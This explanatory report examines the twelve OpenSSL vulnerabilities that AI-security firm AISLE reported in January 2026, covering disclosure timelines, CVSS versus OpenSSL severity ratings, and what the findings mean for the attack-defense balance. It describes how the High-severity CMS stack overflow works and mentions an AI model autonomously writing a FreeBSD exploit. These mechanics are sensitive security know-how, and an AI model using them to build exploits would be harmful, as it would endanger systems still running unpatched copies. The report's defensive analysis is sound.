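# AISLE's OpenSSL findings as evidence on AI and the balance between cyber attack and defense

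## OpenSSL, security flaws and the balance between attack and defense

On January 27, 2026, the OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used library of encryption software, fixed twelve security flaws. AISLE, a company that searches code with an AI system, had reported all of them. The findings are relevant to an existing dispute over whether AI that finds software flaws does more for defenders, who can fix them first, or for attackers, who can use them.

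A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method or program that uses such a mistake to do harm. Many vulnerabilities never get an exploit, which is one reason the number of flaws is a poor measure of danger.

### What OpenSSL does and who has examined it

OpenSSL is a library, which is ready-made code that other programs use. It is best known for implementing TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that the site is genuine. Most websites with secure connections run OpenSSL, and so do databases, mail programs and phones. The code is open source, so anyone can read it, including attackers. Most of it is written in C, a programming language in which programmers must check for themselves that data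 fits in the memory available for it.

Few people looked closely at OpenSSL until April 7, 2014, when a flaw called Heartbleed was disclosed. The flaw was in a "heartbeat" feature, in which one computer sends another a short text and a number giving the text's length, and the other sends the text back. The code never checked that the number matched the text. An attacker could send a few letters, state a much greater length, and receive the letters plus whatever lay next to them in memory, up to 64 kibibytes at a time. That could include passwords and the private keys with which a site proves its identity. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that 24 to 55 percent of popular sites using TLS were vulnerable.

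Before Heartbleed, the OpenSSL project was nearly inactive. Walden counts no full-time developers and about $2,000 a year in donations; Communications of the ACM gave the same sum but reported one full-time developer and some income from consulting. After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation started a fund that paid for two full-time developers and an audit, and donations paid for two more developers. By the end of 2016, the number of code changes per month had tripled. People reported 66 vulnerabilities in the roughly sixteen years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after it, because more people were searching the code, not because it had become worse. Walden concludes that a low count of known vulnerabilities may only mean that a project spends little effort on finding them. The same caution applies to the twelve vulnerabilities of January 2026.

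Specialists have audited parts of the library several times since. In 2015 auditors reviewed it by hand and by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. They found no flaw of Moderate or worse severity in any released version, according to OpenSSL (2016), and the project then adopted fuzzing permanently. Two engineers at Quarkslab (2019) spent a total of 60 working days on version 1.1.1. In 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits examined libcrypto, the half of OpenSSL that handles general cryptography. According to OpenSSL (2024), the auditors reported 24 findings, none serious enough for a public identifier, and judged the code overall to be "defensively implemented and well tested". Six auditors from 7ASecurity (2026) spent 35 working days on a new OpenSSL feature in November and December 2025, while AISLE was submitting its reports.

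This is a great deal of attention by the standards of open-source software, but it amounts to a few months of specialists' work, spread over a decade, on a library that already had more than 116,000 program statements in version 1.1.1. Although OpenSSL has been heavily examined, an expert has not necessarily read every line recently.

### The life of a flaw

The most serious of the twelve flaws, CVE-2025-15467, entered OpenSSL with version 3.0, released in 2021. It is in the code that reads CMS (Cryptographic Message Syntax), a format for signed and encrypted messages that secure email uses. Some of these messages carry an initialization vector, a short value that makes two encryptions of the same text come out differently. OpenSSL copied this value into a fixed-size memory slot without checking that it fit. A sender could supply a value that was too long and overwrite neighboring memory,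 which could crash the program or possibly make it run the sender's own code. Tomas Mraz, chief technology officer of the OpenSSL Foundation, explained in *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (2026) that the attacker needed no key because OpenSSL copied the value before checking that the message was authentic.

For about four years, then, the flaw was available to anyone who looked in the right place. The Trail of Bits auditors examined the library that contained it and did not report it. An attacker who found it in that period would have had a zero-day: a vulnerability unknown to the maintainers, so that no fix exists. (The word does not imply that anyone has used it in an attack.)

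Stanislav Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, reported the flaw to OpenSSL on December 14, 2025, and Igor Ustinov developed the fix. Both sides followed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and the flaw is made public only when a fix is ready. Under OpenSSL's *Security Policy*, the project usually sends details and patches to makers of operating systems two weeks before a release, so they can prepare their own updates. About a week before the release, it tells the public only the date and the severity. The private stage lasted 44 days, though OpenSSL's stated aim is no more than a month when it controls the timing. During this stage, an attacker can still exploit the flaw by finding it independently or obtaining leaked details, and each organization that receives early notice adds to the risk of a leak.

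On January 27 OpenSSL published the advisory along with repaired versions. Users learn from the advisory that they should update, but attackers can also compare the old code with the new to find the mistake. From that day the vulnerability was a known flaw, or N-day, meaning that it was public and had been fixed upstream, by the project that writes the code. Anyone downstream, where people ship or run copies of the code, still had the flaw until they installed the fix.

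Downstream, two Linux distributions released fixes quickly. AlmaLinux issued corrected packages on January 28 (AlmaLinux, *ALSA-2026:1472*, 2026). At Mageia, Salguero opened a case on January 28, and the team resolved it by January 30 (Salguero, *openssl new security issues*, 2026). But these are the dates on which updates became available, and server operators still have to install them. Eleven weeks after the Heartbleed fix, more than 300,000 public web servers still lacked it, and a search in July 2019 found some 91,000 devices that were still vulnerable.

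The January advisory was also incomplete. On February 10, Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix reported that a second type of CMS message triggered the same flaw, and OpenSSL corrected the advisory. Many operators decide how urgently to update by checking whether data an attacker controls can reach the flawed code in their product. An operator whose software handled only the second type of message could reasonably have concluded from the January advisory that the flaw was unreachable, and still have been exposed.

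### CVE numbers, severity and CVSS

A CVE is the public identifier a vulnerability receives once the responsible body accepts it as one. OpenSSL assigns no CVE to a mistake that never reached a released version, and its current policy excludes whole classes of attack, such as those that rely on hardware faults. OpenSSL wrote at the time of the 2015 audit report that many of the "vulnerabilities" in it would not have qualified for a CVE either, because nobody could exploit them in practice or because they required an error in the application that used the library.

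OpenSSL then places each accepted flaw on one of four levels. It had three until 2015, when it added Critical because High covered too wide a range, as OpenSSL's *New severity level, "Critical"* (2015) explains. This is the scheme as of late 2026:

| Level | Typical flaw | Handling |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Affects common configurations and is likely to be exploitable, for example to steal a server's private keys | Private; new release of all supported versions as soon as possible |
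| High | Lower risk, perhaps because the configuration is less common or exploitation less likely | Private, ideally for no more than a month; new release of all supported versions |
| Moderate | Only crashes a program, or lies in a less common protocol | Private until the next scheduled release |
| Low | Needs several unlikely conditions, or touches only the command-line tool | Public repair; the fix ships in the next scheduled release |

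The bottom row is new. In a mid-2026 version of the policy, OpenSSL still handled Low flaws much like Moderate ones.

News reports often quote a different figure, the CVSS score (Common Vulnerability Scoring System), which runs from 0 to 10 and appears in the US National Vulnerability Database. Whoever assigns the basic score answers a fixed set of questions, including whether the attacker can work over a network, whether the attack needs a password or a click by the victim, and whether it lets the attacker read data, alter data or stop the service. The questions don't cover how many installations use the flawed function, and OpenSSL declines to use CVSS for roughly that reason.

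OpenSSL's severity ratings and CVSS scores can differ widely. CVE-2026-28386, a later AISLE find, can crash a program on certain processors under narrow conditions. Fort acknowledges in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that OpenSSL rated it Low, while the US database scored it 9.1, or Critical. Heartbleed has a lower CVSS score, 7.5, because it let attackers read memory but not change it, even though it allowed the theft of private keys from much of the web. Scorers also sometimes disagree about the same flaw. Fort gives CVE-2025-15467 a score of 8.8, while BeyondMachines' *OpenSSL Patches 12 Vulnerabilities Including One Critical RCE* gives it 9.8.

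OpenSSL's own severity ratings are judgments too. Exploiting January's one Moderate flaw requires a malicious PKCS#12 file, a container that normally holds private keys, and the project had reasoned that applications rarely accept such files from untrusted sources. Demi Marie Obenour, a reader of a security mailing list, doubted this because uploading a key and certificate together can be easier for users. Mraz (2026), in *Re: OpenSSL Security Advisory*, replied that the practice was still "uncommon enough" for the flaw to stay at Moderate. Neither gave a count of the applications that accept such files from untrusted sources.

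### AISLE

The company was founded in 2024, according to Evertiq's *Cohere to acquire AISLE to advance cyber-resilient sovereign AI* (2026), and operates from Prague and San Francisco. Its chief executive, Ondrej Vlcek, formerly ran the antivirus maker Avast. His co-founders were Jaya Baloo, who had led security at several large companies, and Fort, who had held research posts at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. When the company launched publicly in October 2025, Vlcek said that AI had so far changed the economics of security almost entirely in favor of malicious actors, and that "AISLE flips the advantage back to defenders" (AISLE, 2025). The company had therefore taken a side in the dispute before the January result.

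AISLE also sells a system that finds flaws in a customer's software and writes repairs for a person to approve. Fort's article presents the OpenSSL work as proof of what that system can do and closes with an invitation to get in touch. On October 15, 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere announced a letter of intent to buy AISLE (Deschamps, 2026, *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle*). Cohere completed the purchase on November 13 and put Vlcek in charge of a new cybersecurity business. None of this casts doubt on the twelve flaws, which OpenSSL itself confirmed and published, but AISLE has a commercial interest in calling them "a watershed moment for AI-powered software security".

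### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent attacks, at given levels of effort on each side. A tool that helps both sides equally may therefore leave the balance unchanged.

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, defines the balance more fully, for a pair of adversaries. The definition compares the value of an operation to the attacker minus its cost, V<sub>a</sub> − C<sub>a</sub>, with the value of the defense minus its cost, V<sub>d</sub> − C<sub>d</sub>. AI that finds flaws can lower both C<sub>a</sub> and C<sub>d</sub>, and the debate is over which falls further. That debate doesn't depend on who is ahead today. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, takes this approach. It reports that scholars lean toward the view that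 cyberspace favors the offense but have reached no consensus, and it examines only how AI may shift the balance from here.

The balance between attack and defense involves three questions that people often conflate: who finds flaws more easily, who acts on them sooner (defenders by installing a fix or attackers by using an exploit), and who suffers less harm. Heartbleed shows how far the answers can differ. Researchers at Google and at the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently found and reported the flaw, so defenders did well at finding it, though reports that attackers knew of it earlier remain in dispute. The record on speed is mixed. The 100 most popular sites had patched within 48 hours, but less popular ones took longer, and the day after disclosure someone used the flaw to take 900 people's social insurance numbers from the Canada Revenue Agency. Although defenders had found the flaw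 and published a fix, attackers used it a week after disclosure to breach Community Health Systems, an American hospital chain, and the theft exposed the records of 4.5 million patients.

AISLE's result is direct evidence about the cost of finding flaws. Its implications for speed and harm depend on people and institutions as well as software, and Slayton's article is most useful on this point. In a policy brief drawn from the article, the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton imagines attackers and defenders hunting for flaws that lie at random in a large system. The defenders are unlikely to find and patch every flaw before an attacker exploits one, and their odds worsen as the system grows. But defenders can check code before they release it, have complete access to their own systems, and can scan and update them routinely. Slayton attributes attackers'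 successes mainly to poor management by defenders and to the attackers' simpler goals. The attackers' advantage shrinks when their goal is harder. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and set the Iranian program back by less than three months. A roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, summarized Slayton's argument as "some kinds of offenses have an advantage against some kinds of defenses".

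When Slayton wrote, skilled labor made up most of the cost of both attack and defense. An AI system that finds flaws makes one part of that labor cheaper, but it does not by itself give a hospital a team to install updates. It is unclear whether AI will also take over that organizational work, though AISLE sells its product partly on the promise that it can.

There are three main readings of the January result: that it favors defenders, that attackers gain from such tools, at least at first, and that it says little about the balance either way. Their holders part on five questions:

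1. Does a code base run out of flaws, as a model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe suggests it can?
2. Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?
3. Can maintainers keep up with the reports?
4. Do users install fixes before attackers use the flaws?
5. Do attackers have the same tools?

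## What AISLE found in OpenSSL and how

### The September 2025 release

AISLE began searching OpenSSL with its AI system in August 2025. Its first results came out on September 30, four months before the January release, when OpenSSL fixed three flaws that Fort had reported on August 9, 16 and 18 (OpenSSL, 2025).

Two of the flaws were memory errors of a kind that is easy to make in C. CVE-2025-9230, rated Moderate, was in the code that decrypts password-protected CMS messages. A faulty length check let OpenSSL read and write a few bytes outside the memory it had reserved. CVE-2025-9232, rated Low, could crash a program that used OpenSSL's built-in web client, but only if a particular environment variable was set and the program was given an IPv6 address.

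CVE-2025-9231, rated Moderate, was a timing flaw in how OpenSSL handled SM2, a Chinese standard for digital signatures, on 64-bit ARM processors. OpenSSL computed the signatures correctly, but the time it took depended slightly on secret values, so an attacker who timed enough signatures might have worked out the private key. Fuzzing would not normally reveal such a flaw, because nothing crashes. Fort measured a timing difference but did not try to recover a key over a network. OpenSSL does not directly support SM2 certificates in TLS, so most TLS users were never exposed.

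Fort (2025), in *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025*, dates the password flaw to late 2009, the SM2 flaw to about two years before the fix, and the web client flaw to about one year before the fix. OpenSSL used AISLE's one-line patch for the web client unchanged, adopted AISLE's approach for SM2, and rewrote AISLE's password patch for clarity while keeping its logic. None of the three flaws affected BoringSSL, Google's fork of OpenSSL, according to BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2025).

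### The twelve flaws of January 2026

OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* names the finder and the author of the fix for each January flaw, so readers can check AISLE's account against the project's records. All the finders below work for AISLE except Hamza of Metadust, who independently reported CVE-2025-11187 about a month after Fort did.

| Identifier | Component | Effect | Severity | Oldest affected version | Finder | Author of the fix |
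|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-15467 | CMS messages | Crash, possibly running the attacker's code | High | 3.0 | Fort | Igor Ustinov |
| CVE-2025-11187 | Integrity check of PKCS#12 files | Crash, possibly running the attacker's code | Moderate | 3.4 | Fort, Petr Šimeček; Hamza | Tomas Mraz |
| CVE-2025-15468 | QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic | Crash | Low | 3.3 (code dates from 3.2) | Fort | Fort |
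| CVE-2025-15469 | Command-line signing tool | Anything after the first 16 MB goes unsigned | Low | 3.5 | Fort | Viktor Dukhovni |
| CVE-2025-66199 | Compressed certificates in TLS 1.3 | Up to about 22 MiB of memory used per connection | Low | 3.3 | Tomas Dulka, Fort | Dulka, Fort |
| CVE-2025-68160 | Line-buffering filter for output | Memory corruption, usually a crash | Low | 1.0.2 | Šimeček, Fort | Fort, Neil Horman |
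| CVE-2025-69418 | OCB encryption mode | Last 1 to 15 bytes left unencrypted | Low | 1.1.1 | Fort | Fort |
| CVE-2025-69419 | Names in PKCS#12 files | One byte written outside reserved memory | Low | 1.1.1 | Fort | Norbert Pócs |
| CVE-2025-69420 | Timestamp responses | Crash | Low | 1.1.1 | Luigino Camastra | Bob Beck |
| CVE-2025-69421 | Decryption of PKCS#12 files | Crash | Low | 1.0.2 | Camastra | Camastra |
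| CVE-2026-22795 | Reading of PKCS#12 files | Crash | Low | 1.1.1 | Camastra | Bob Beck |
| CVE-2026-22796 | Signatures in PKCS#7, the forerunner of CMS | Crash | Low | 1.0.2 | Camastra | Bob Beck |

Of the twelve flaws, one is rated High, one Moderate and ten Low. Six are in code that reads CMS, PKCS#7 or PKCS#12 data. Only two are in the code for QUIC and TLS, the protocols that carry web traffic, and an attacker could use either flaw only to crash a program or exhaust its memory. None affects OpenSSL's FIPS modules, which contain the algorithms approved for US government use. AISLE therefore found most of the flaws in less used parts of the library, though those parts ship with every copy and some programs depend on them.

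AISLE wrote five of the twelve fixes, one of them with Horman. Other people wrote the remaining seven, including the fixes for the flaws rated High and Moderate. AISLE says its proposals "either informed or were directly adopted by" the OpenSSL team in every case. That could be true even of the seven fixes AISLE didn't write, since a developer can read a proposed patch and then write a different one.

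The version column can understate a flaw's age because OpenSSL analyzed only the releases it still supported. The oldest of these was 1.0.2, so a flaw listed under 1.0.2 may be much older. OpenSSL did not check 3.1 or 3.2, so the QUIC flaw appears under 3.3 although the faulty code arrived with 3.2.

Fort dates three of the flaws to between 1998 and 2000. One, CVE-2026-22796, came from SSLeay, the Eric Young library on which OpenSSL was built. OpenSSL's records do not give years for the three, but they fit Fort's dates because exactly three of the twelve flaws affect version 1.0.2. All three are rated Low severity. CVE-2026-22796 can only crash a program that uses an outdated interface, and CVE-2025-69421 can only crash one that reads a malformed PKCS#12 file. CVE-2025-68160 is in a filter that OpenSSL's own tools use mostly on VMS, an old operating system.

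The two most serious flaws were in fairly new code, which had had less time to benefit from the long scrutiny OpenSSL is known for. The flaw rated High affects only version 3.0 and later, and the one rated Moderate affects only version 3.4 and later. It is therefore wrong to say that AISLE found a 25-year-old flaw through which attackers could take over computers.

### The count of "13 of 14"

After the January release, Fort, in *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*, credited AISLE with 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned in 2025, which matches OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5*. Three of the 13 come from September and ten from January; the other two January flaws have 2026 CVE numbers. Alexandr Sosedkin of Red Hat reported the 14th, CVE-2025-4575. Because of a copying error, a command meant to mark a certificate as rejected for some purpose marked it as trusted instead.

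The figure counts identifiers that begin with "CVE-2025", though, and a CVE number need not match the year of publication. Ten of AISLE's thirteen became public in 2026. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.4* also includes a timing flaw, found by George Pantelakis of Red Hat, that was published on January 20, 2025, under a 2024 number. OpenSSL's *Security advisory list (txt)* includes a further advisory on February 11. AISLE therefore found three of the at least six flaws published in 2025 and all twelve published in January 2026. This is still a remarkable share for one company, but it rose suddenly late in the year rather than being near-total throughout.

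According to Mraz, OpenSSL received the first of the twelve reports behind the January release on September 11, 2025, and the last two on January 8, 2026. Ten of the twelve arrived on or after December 1, including six between December 13 and December 16.

### Flaws caught before release

AISLE also counts six problems it found in code OpenSSL had not yet released. They have no CVE, so they are not in the totals above. Fort describes one in the code for OCSP, a protocol for checking whether a certificate has been revoked. The new code could free the same memory twice, which can corrupt a program's record of what memory is in use. The developers merged a fix before any user received the code, and the note attached to the change credits Fort with reporting the problem and proposing the fix. In another, a command did not always set proper permissions on the files where it saved private keys.

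AISLE's system now reviews proposed changes to OpenSSL as developers submit them. Mraz once asked it to examine code for a new cipher, and it raised six possible problems, including a write outside reserved memory. These are separate from the six that AISLE counts for 2025. Catching flaws before release is best for users because they have no update to install. It is also the part of AISLE's work that outsiders will find hardest to measure, because OpenSSL's vulnerability pages do not cover flaws that never shipped.

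### How the High flaw worked

CVE-2025-15467 arises when a program decrypts a CMS message encrypted with AES-GCM or a similar method. These methods also attach a tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect tampering. To decrypt the message and check the tag, the recipient's program needs the initialization vector, which the sender includes in the message.

OpenSSL set aside 16 bytes for the vector on the stack, the region of memory where a running program keeps temporary values. The stack also holds the address at which the program should continue once the current function finishes. OpenSSL copied the vector without checking that the length given in the message was at most 16 bytes, so a longer vector could overwrite that address too. The tag doesn't prevent this, because a program must read the vector before it can check the tag.

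The overflow would probably crash the program. To run their own code, attackers would have to overwrite the stack in a controlled way, and modern systems have defenses against this. One is the stack canary, a secret value placed next to the function's temporary data. The program checks the canary before the function finishes and stops if it has changed. Another defense places programs at random positions in memory, so attackers don't know which address to write. AISLE judges in *OpenSSL Stack Overflow* that running code would probably take a second vulnerability, one that leaks the canary or memory addresses. OpenSSL says the outcome depends on the platform and how the program was compiled. Exploits soon appeared online, but a web server that only handles TLS connections does not normally decrypt CMS messages.

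### Why the score is both 9.8 and 8.8

The two CVSS scores published for this flaw, 9.8 and 8.8, differ in one of the metrics used to calculate them. Fort's article on AI security research cites 9.8 and attributes it to NIST, the agency that runs the US National Vulnerability Database. He later used 8.8, which also appears in Intruder's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026), a tracker that relays data from that database.

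The higher score applies if an attack succeeds without any action by the victim. ALT Linux's *ALT-PU-2026-11342-4* (2026) still listed that score in August. The lower score applies if the victim has to do something, such as open a message. Chainguard's *CGA-8f29-c4cw-qq97* (2026) listed the lower score in a record last changed on January 29, so both scores were in use almost from the start. The impact part of the CVSS score is 5.9 either way, but the part for ease of exploitation drops from 3.9 to 2.8 if the victim has to act. The formula adds the two parts and rounds up.

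Either answer can be reasonable, depending on the software. In a mail program, a person usually has to open the encrypted message, but a company's mail gateway may decrypt messages as they arrive, with nobody involved.

Both scores also depend on a larger assumption, that a successful attack lets the attacker read data, change data and stop the service, which in practice means running code. For an attack that could only crash the program, the same formula gives 7.5 if the victim doesn't have to do anything and 6.5 if they do. OpenSSL's own rating of High seems the better guide because it also reflects how few installations use the function.

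### What a Low rating means

CVE-2025-69418 can look alarming, but its severity is Low. It concerns OCB, another method that encrypts a message and attaches a tag. OCB processes a message in 16-byte blocks, and separate code handles any bytes left over at the end.

On processors with built-in support for encryption, OpenSSL used a faster routine for the full blocks. The routine did not update the program's record of how far it had got, so the code for the remaining bytes started again at the beginning of the message and never reached the end. The last 1 to 15 bytes stayed unencrypted, and the tag did not cover them, so someone could also have altered them without detection.

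This is a basic failure for an encryption library, but it causes harm only under certain conditions. The application must call OpenSSL's low-level OCB functions directly and pass the whole message in one call, with a length that is not a multiple of 16 bytes, on a processor with the faster routine. Most applications use a higher-level interface, which avoids the mistake by passing the full blocks and the remainder in separate calls. TLS does not use OCB.

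So "Low" here reflects how few programs are exposed, though the consequence for one that is exposed could be serious. For other Low flaws, the consequence is slight too. CVE-2026-22795, for example, makes a program read from an address between 0 and 255. Most modern operating systems leave that range empty, so the program reliably crashes. Fort is right that even a Low rating means OpenSSL accepted the flaw as a real vulnerability, but ten Low flaws together are still less serious than Heartbleed.

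In June, Mraz revised OpenSSL's security policy to adjust the severity levels and clarify which attacks are out of scope (*Address some of the issues with the security policy*, 2026). The January ratings are therefore not quite comparable with later ones.

### How AISLE describes its system

OpenSSL's records confirm that the flaws are real and that people at AISLE reported them. The records do not show how AISLE found them, because OpenSSL credits Fort, Šimeček, Dulka and Camastra by name, as it would any researchers. The claim that an AI system found the flaws comes from AISLE, as does almost everything known about the method. There is no particular reason to doubt the claim, since AISLE has reported flaws in many other projects at a rate that would be hard for a small team to reach by hand.

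According to Fort, the system scans the code, analyzes what it finds and sorts the candidates. Where necessary and possible, it builds an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. It then writes a patch and checks that the patch works. In their conference talk *AI Found 12 Zero-Days In OpenSSL*, Krivka and Vlcek (2026) presented the system as a pipeline of several stages run by AI agents, meaning models that carry out a task by taking actions such as running programs.

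People at AISLE choose the targets and oversee and improve the system, but Fort says they do not look for vulnerabilities themselves. For prominent projects such as OpenSSL, they also review the fixes and reports before sending them, though Fort says this review rarely changes anything. Each report contained steps to reproduce the problem, an analysis of its cause and a proposed patch.

AISLE chose OpenSSL deliberately. Fort argues that no artificial benchmark captures how hard it is to get a CVE from a well-defended project, whose maintainers have little time and good reason to reject doubtful reports. Their acceptance is a stricter test than a company's own scoring, but it covers only the reports AISLE submitted, not everything its system produced.

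Fort has also said that AISLE found the twelve flaws without formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a program. The company added some later. By his account, the January results came from the system as it stood around mid-autumn 2025. Most of the reports date from December, so AISLE may have spent some weeks checking its findings, or the system may have changed little in between. Either way, the results show what such systems could do about a year ago.

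### What AISLE has not disclosed

AISLE has not named the models behind the OpenSSL findings. Intelligibberish's *AI Finds 12 Zero-Days in OpenSSL That Humans Missed for 25 Years* (2026) attributes them to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. But Anthropic announced that model in February 2026, after OpenSSL had published the fixes, and Fort wrote that week that all of AISLE's findings predated the announcement. The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic said at the time that Opus 4.6 had helped find more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software.

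In June 2026, Fort said that AISLE combines proprietary models with open-source ones that it has trained further on its own security expertise, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). The system AISLE used the previous autumn may have been different. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that the system around the model matters more than the model. He bases this on a test in which small, cheap models recovered much of the analysis behind flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase a far more powerful model. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Without knowing which models AISLE ran on OpenSSL, outsiders cannot judge how much of the January result came from the models and how much from the rest of the system.

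The cost is also unknown, because AISLE has not published how much money, computing power or staff time it spent on OpenSSL. Axios reports that AISLE's approach costs a fraction of what brute-force searches with frontier models do, but gives no figure. The result shows that a company founded only the year before could afford the search. In Slayton's terms, this suggests that C<sub>d</sub>, the cost of defense, has fallen for the task of finding flaws. The published information is not enough to estimate how far it has fallen or what the same search would cost an attacker.

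AISLE also has not said how many candidates the system produced for OpenSSL, how many its staff discarded, or how many reports OpenSSL turned down. Krivka and Vlcek put the rate of false alarms below 5 percent, but that figure covers all of AISLE's work on open-source software, which by then included more than 500 verified vulnerabilities. If the rate counts only reports that had already passed every check, the system may have raised many more false alarms that maintainers never saw. Mraz praised "the high quality of the reports", which suggests that few bad ones reached OpenSSL but doesn't show how much work AISLE did to filter them.

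## The view that the result favors defenders

Stanislav Fort, who reported or co-reported eight of the twelve January flaws, wrote on the day of the release that nobody yet knew whether AI that finds flaws would help attackers or defenders more, but that he expected it to help defenders. In February he repeated this belief "with appropriate uncertainty" and acknowledged that attackers could in principle use the same capabilities. He has suggested testing it by tracking the number of CVEs, their severity and the harm they do over the coming years, and by seeing whether the software people run contains fewer exploitable flaws.

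Other early commenters were favorable but said less about the balance between attack and defense. Fort reports that Daniel Stenberg, who created and leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, was "a little amazed" by the number of CVEs and saw in them what AI can do for open-source security "when used for good". A day earlier, Stenberg had announced that curl would end its rewards for reported flaws because worthless AI-written submissions were flooding the project. He praised AISLE's work but made no prediction about attackers. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, expected both attackers and defenders to use the capability and did not say which would gain more.

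In the same week as Fort's article, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic made a more urgent case that defenders should secure as much code as possible "while the window exists". This implies a temporary lead, whereas Fort expects a more lasting one. Defenders could gain a lead just by starting to search sooner, but it would last only if software became harder to attack even once attackers had equally good tools.

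The argument for a lasting advantage has four premises:

1. Finding flaws was the hard part of securing software, and fixing them is easier to scale.
2. A fix is permanent and shared, so one upstream repair protects every product that uses the library.
3. Defenders can search first, because they can check code before they release it.
4. Attackers lose whatever flaws they were holding when defenders fix them.

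The January result directly shows that defenders can find and fix flaws in an important library before any known use. OpenSSL had fixes ready for all twelve flaws when it published them. About two days later, *Emerging Threat*, an advisory from the security company CyCognito, said there were no confirmed public reports of attacks using the flaw rated High. It also advised customers to treat the question as uncertain, since an attack on a mail gateway, for example, might not be traced to OpenSSL. The four premises go further, and the January evidence supports some of them better than others.

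### Finding flaws as the hard part

Fort wrote that "the hard part was always finding what to fix" and that repair "scales more easily" once defenders know what is broken. In January he had limited the claim to important projects that release updates often.

The dates in OpenSSL's advisory fit this view. The High-severity flaw had been in the code for about four years and the oldest flaws for more than 25. OpenSSL published the fixes 19 to 138 days after the first report Mraz lists for each flaw, with a median of 43 days. Some of that time went on coordination and waiting for the release, so the repairs probably took less. But these periods don't measure how much work it took to find or fix the flaws. Even a flaw that would not be hard to find can survive for decades if hardly anyone looks at that part of the code.

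AI can also do some of the fixing. By April 2026, AISLE had found 20 OpenSSL flaws over three releases, and Fort says OpenSSL accepted AISLE's fixes for ten of them, as written or with small changes. But in the same article he calls writing a usable patch "a different kind of problem" from finding a flaw. The patch has to work in every affected version, follow the project's conventions, avoid breaking anything else and satisfy experienced reviewers. This is in tension with his view that finding flaws was the hard part.

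Anthropic's experience was similar. Carlini and colleagues at first had the company's own security researchers check each flaw and write the patches by hand. As the findings piled up, they brought in outside researchers, and they were still working on automating the patches. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, a deliberately optimistic essay from April 2026, Schneier also doubts that AI will fix flaws as easily as it finds them, because fixing often requires broader testing and understanding.

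The premise holds only if the capacity to review and repair flaws and release the fixes grows about as fast as the capacity to find them. OpenSSL kept up with twelve flaws, but that is weak evidence of how it or a smaller project would cope with several hundred.

A stronger version of the argument compares what each side must do after finding a flaw. Fort points out that defenders often don't need to build a complete exploit. A developer can add a missing length check without proving that anyone could have used the mistake, but an attacker needs a working exploit. For the flaw rated High, an attacker would probably have needed a second vulnerability to get around the defenses on modern systems. If exploits stay difficult to build, making flaws easier to find should help defenders more than attackers.

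But exploits are also becoming easier to write. Anthropic's Mythos model had by then written one on its own for the FreeBSD operating system. The attack code was too large for the space available through the flaw, so Mythos split it across 15 network requests. None of the smaller models Fort tested proposed this. Several proposed other workarounds, which he did not try.

### One repair for many products

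OpenSSL is a good library for defenders to work on because so much other software depends on it. Fort argued in January that fixing such libraries brings compounding returns, since everything built on them inherits the improvement. Schneier argues that a defender who finds a flaw can patch it and "deny it to attackers forever". An attacker who finds the same flaw can use it only until the targets install a fix.

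Shared code also helps attackers. Schneier notes that they can spread the effort of finding a flaw over many targets, and a flaw in a common library gives them more targets than one in a single company's program. Defenders have an advantage because their benefit from shared code lasts.

The January release also shows limits on how widely OpenSSL shares repairs. Seven of the twelve flaws, all seven rated Low, affect version 1.1.1. Mraz told users that the corrected releases of 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 were only for premium support customers. OpenSSL issued no corrected releases of the unsupported versions 3.1 and 3.2, although the High flaw affects 3.0 and 3.3 and so very likely the versions between them. Users of 3.1 and 3.2 have to move to a newer version unless another supplier adapts the repair.

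Even after OpenSSL fixes a supported version, some copies can remain vulnerable. Many applications include their own copy of OpenSSL, as CyCognito explains, and updating the operating system's copy does not fix those copies. Someone has to rebuild the application or get a new version from its supplier. The premise therefore depends on people downstream passing on and installing the repair, and readers cannot tell from OpenSSL's advisory whether they did.

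The claim that fixes are permanent also needs some qualification, because a fix removes a mistake from one place and programmers often make the same mistake elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 found such a flaw in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. After other methods had failed, the model found a security fix in the record of past code changes. It then looked for other places that used the same function but lacked the fix, and built a file that crashed the program through one of them. Defenders can use this method to finish incomplete repairs, but attackers can also use it to find flaws that defenders missed.

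The gains add up only if developers don't introduce new flaws as fast as they remove old ones. Fort has acknowledged that nobody knows how many flaws OpenSSL contains, so he cannot say how much difference AISLE has made to the library's overall security.

### Checking code before release

A reader called Rontea, commenting on Schneier's post about the January result, argued that defenders had the edge "for the moment" because they could build these tools into software development and fix problems before release. In a later essay, Schneier imagines this as normal practice. He thinks developers might ship code with no easily found vulnerabilities, though he does not expect them to eliminate vulnerabilities entirely. In his view, new software would then favor the defender, but old, unmaintained software would remain a problem.

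All twelve flaws were in released code, where attackers could already look for them, in most cases for years, so they are not examples of defenders searching first. They do suggest that checking code before release could be valuable. Five of them, including January's two most serious, rated High and Moderate, arrived with version 3.0 or later, so OpenSSL was still adding serious flaws long after Heartbleed had brought it money and attention.

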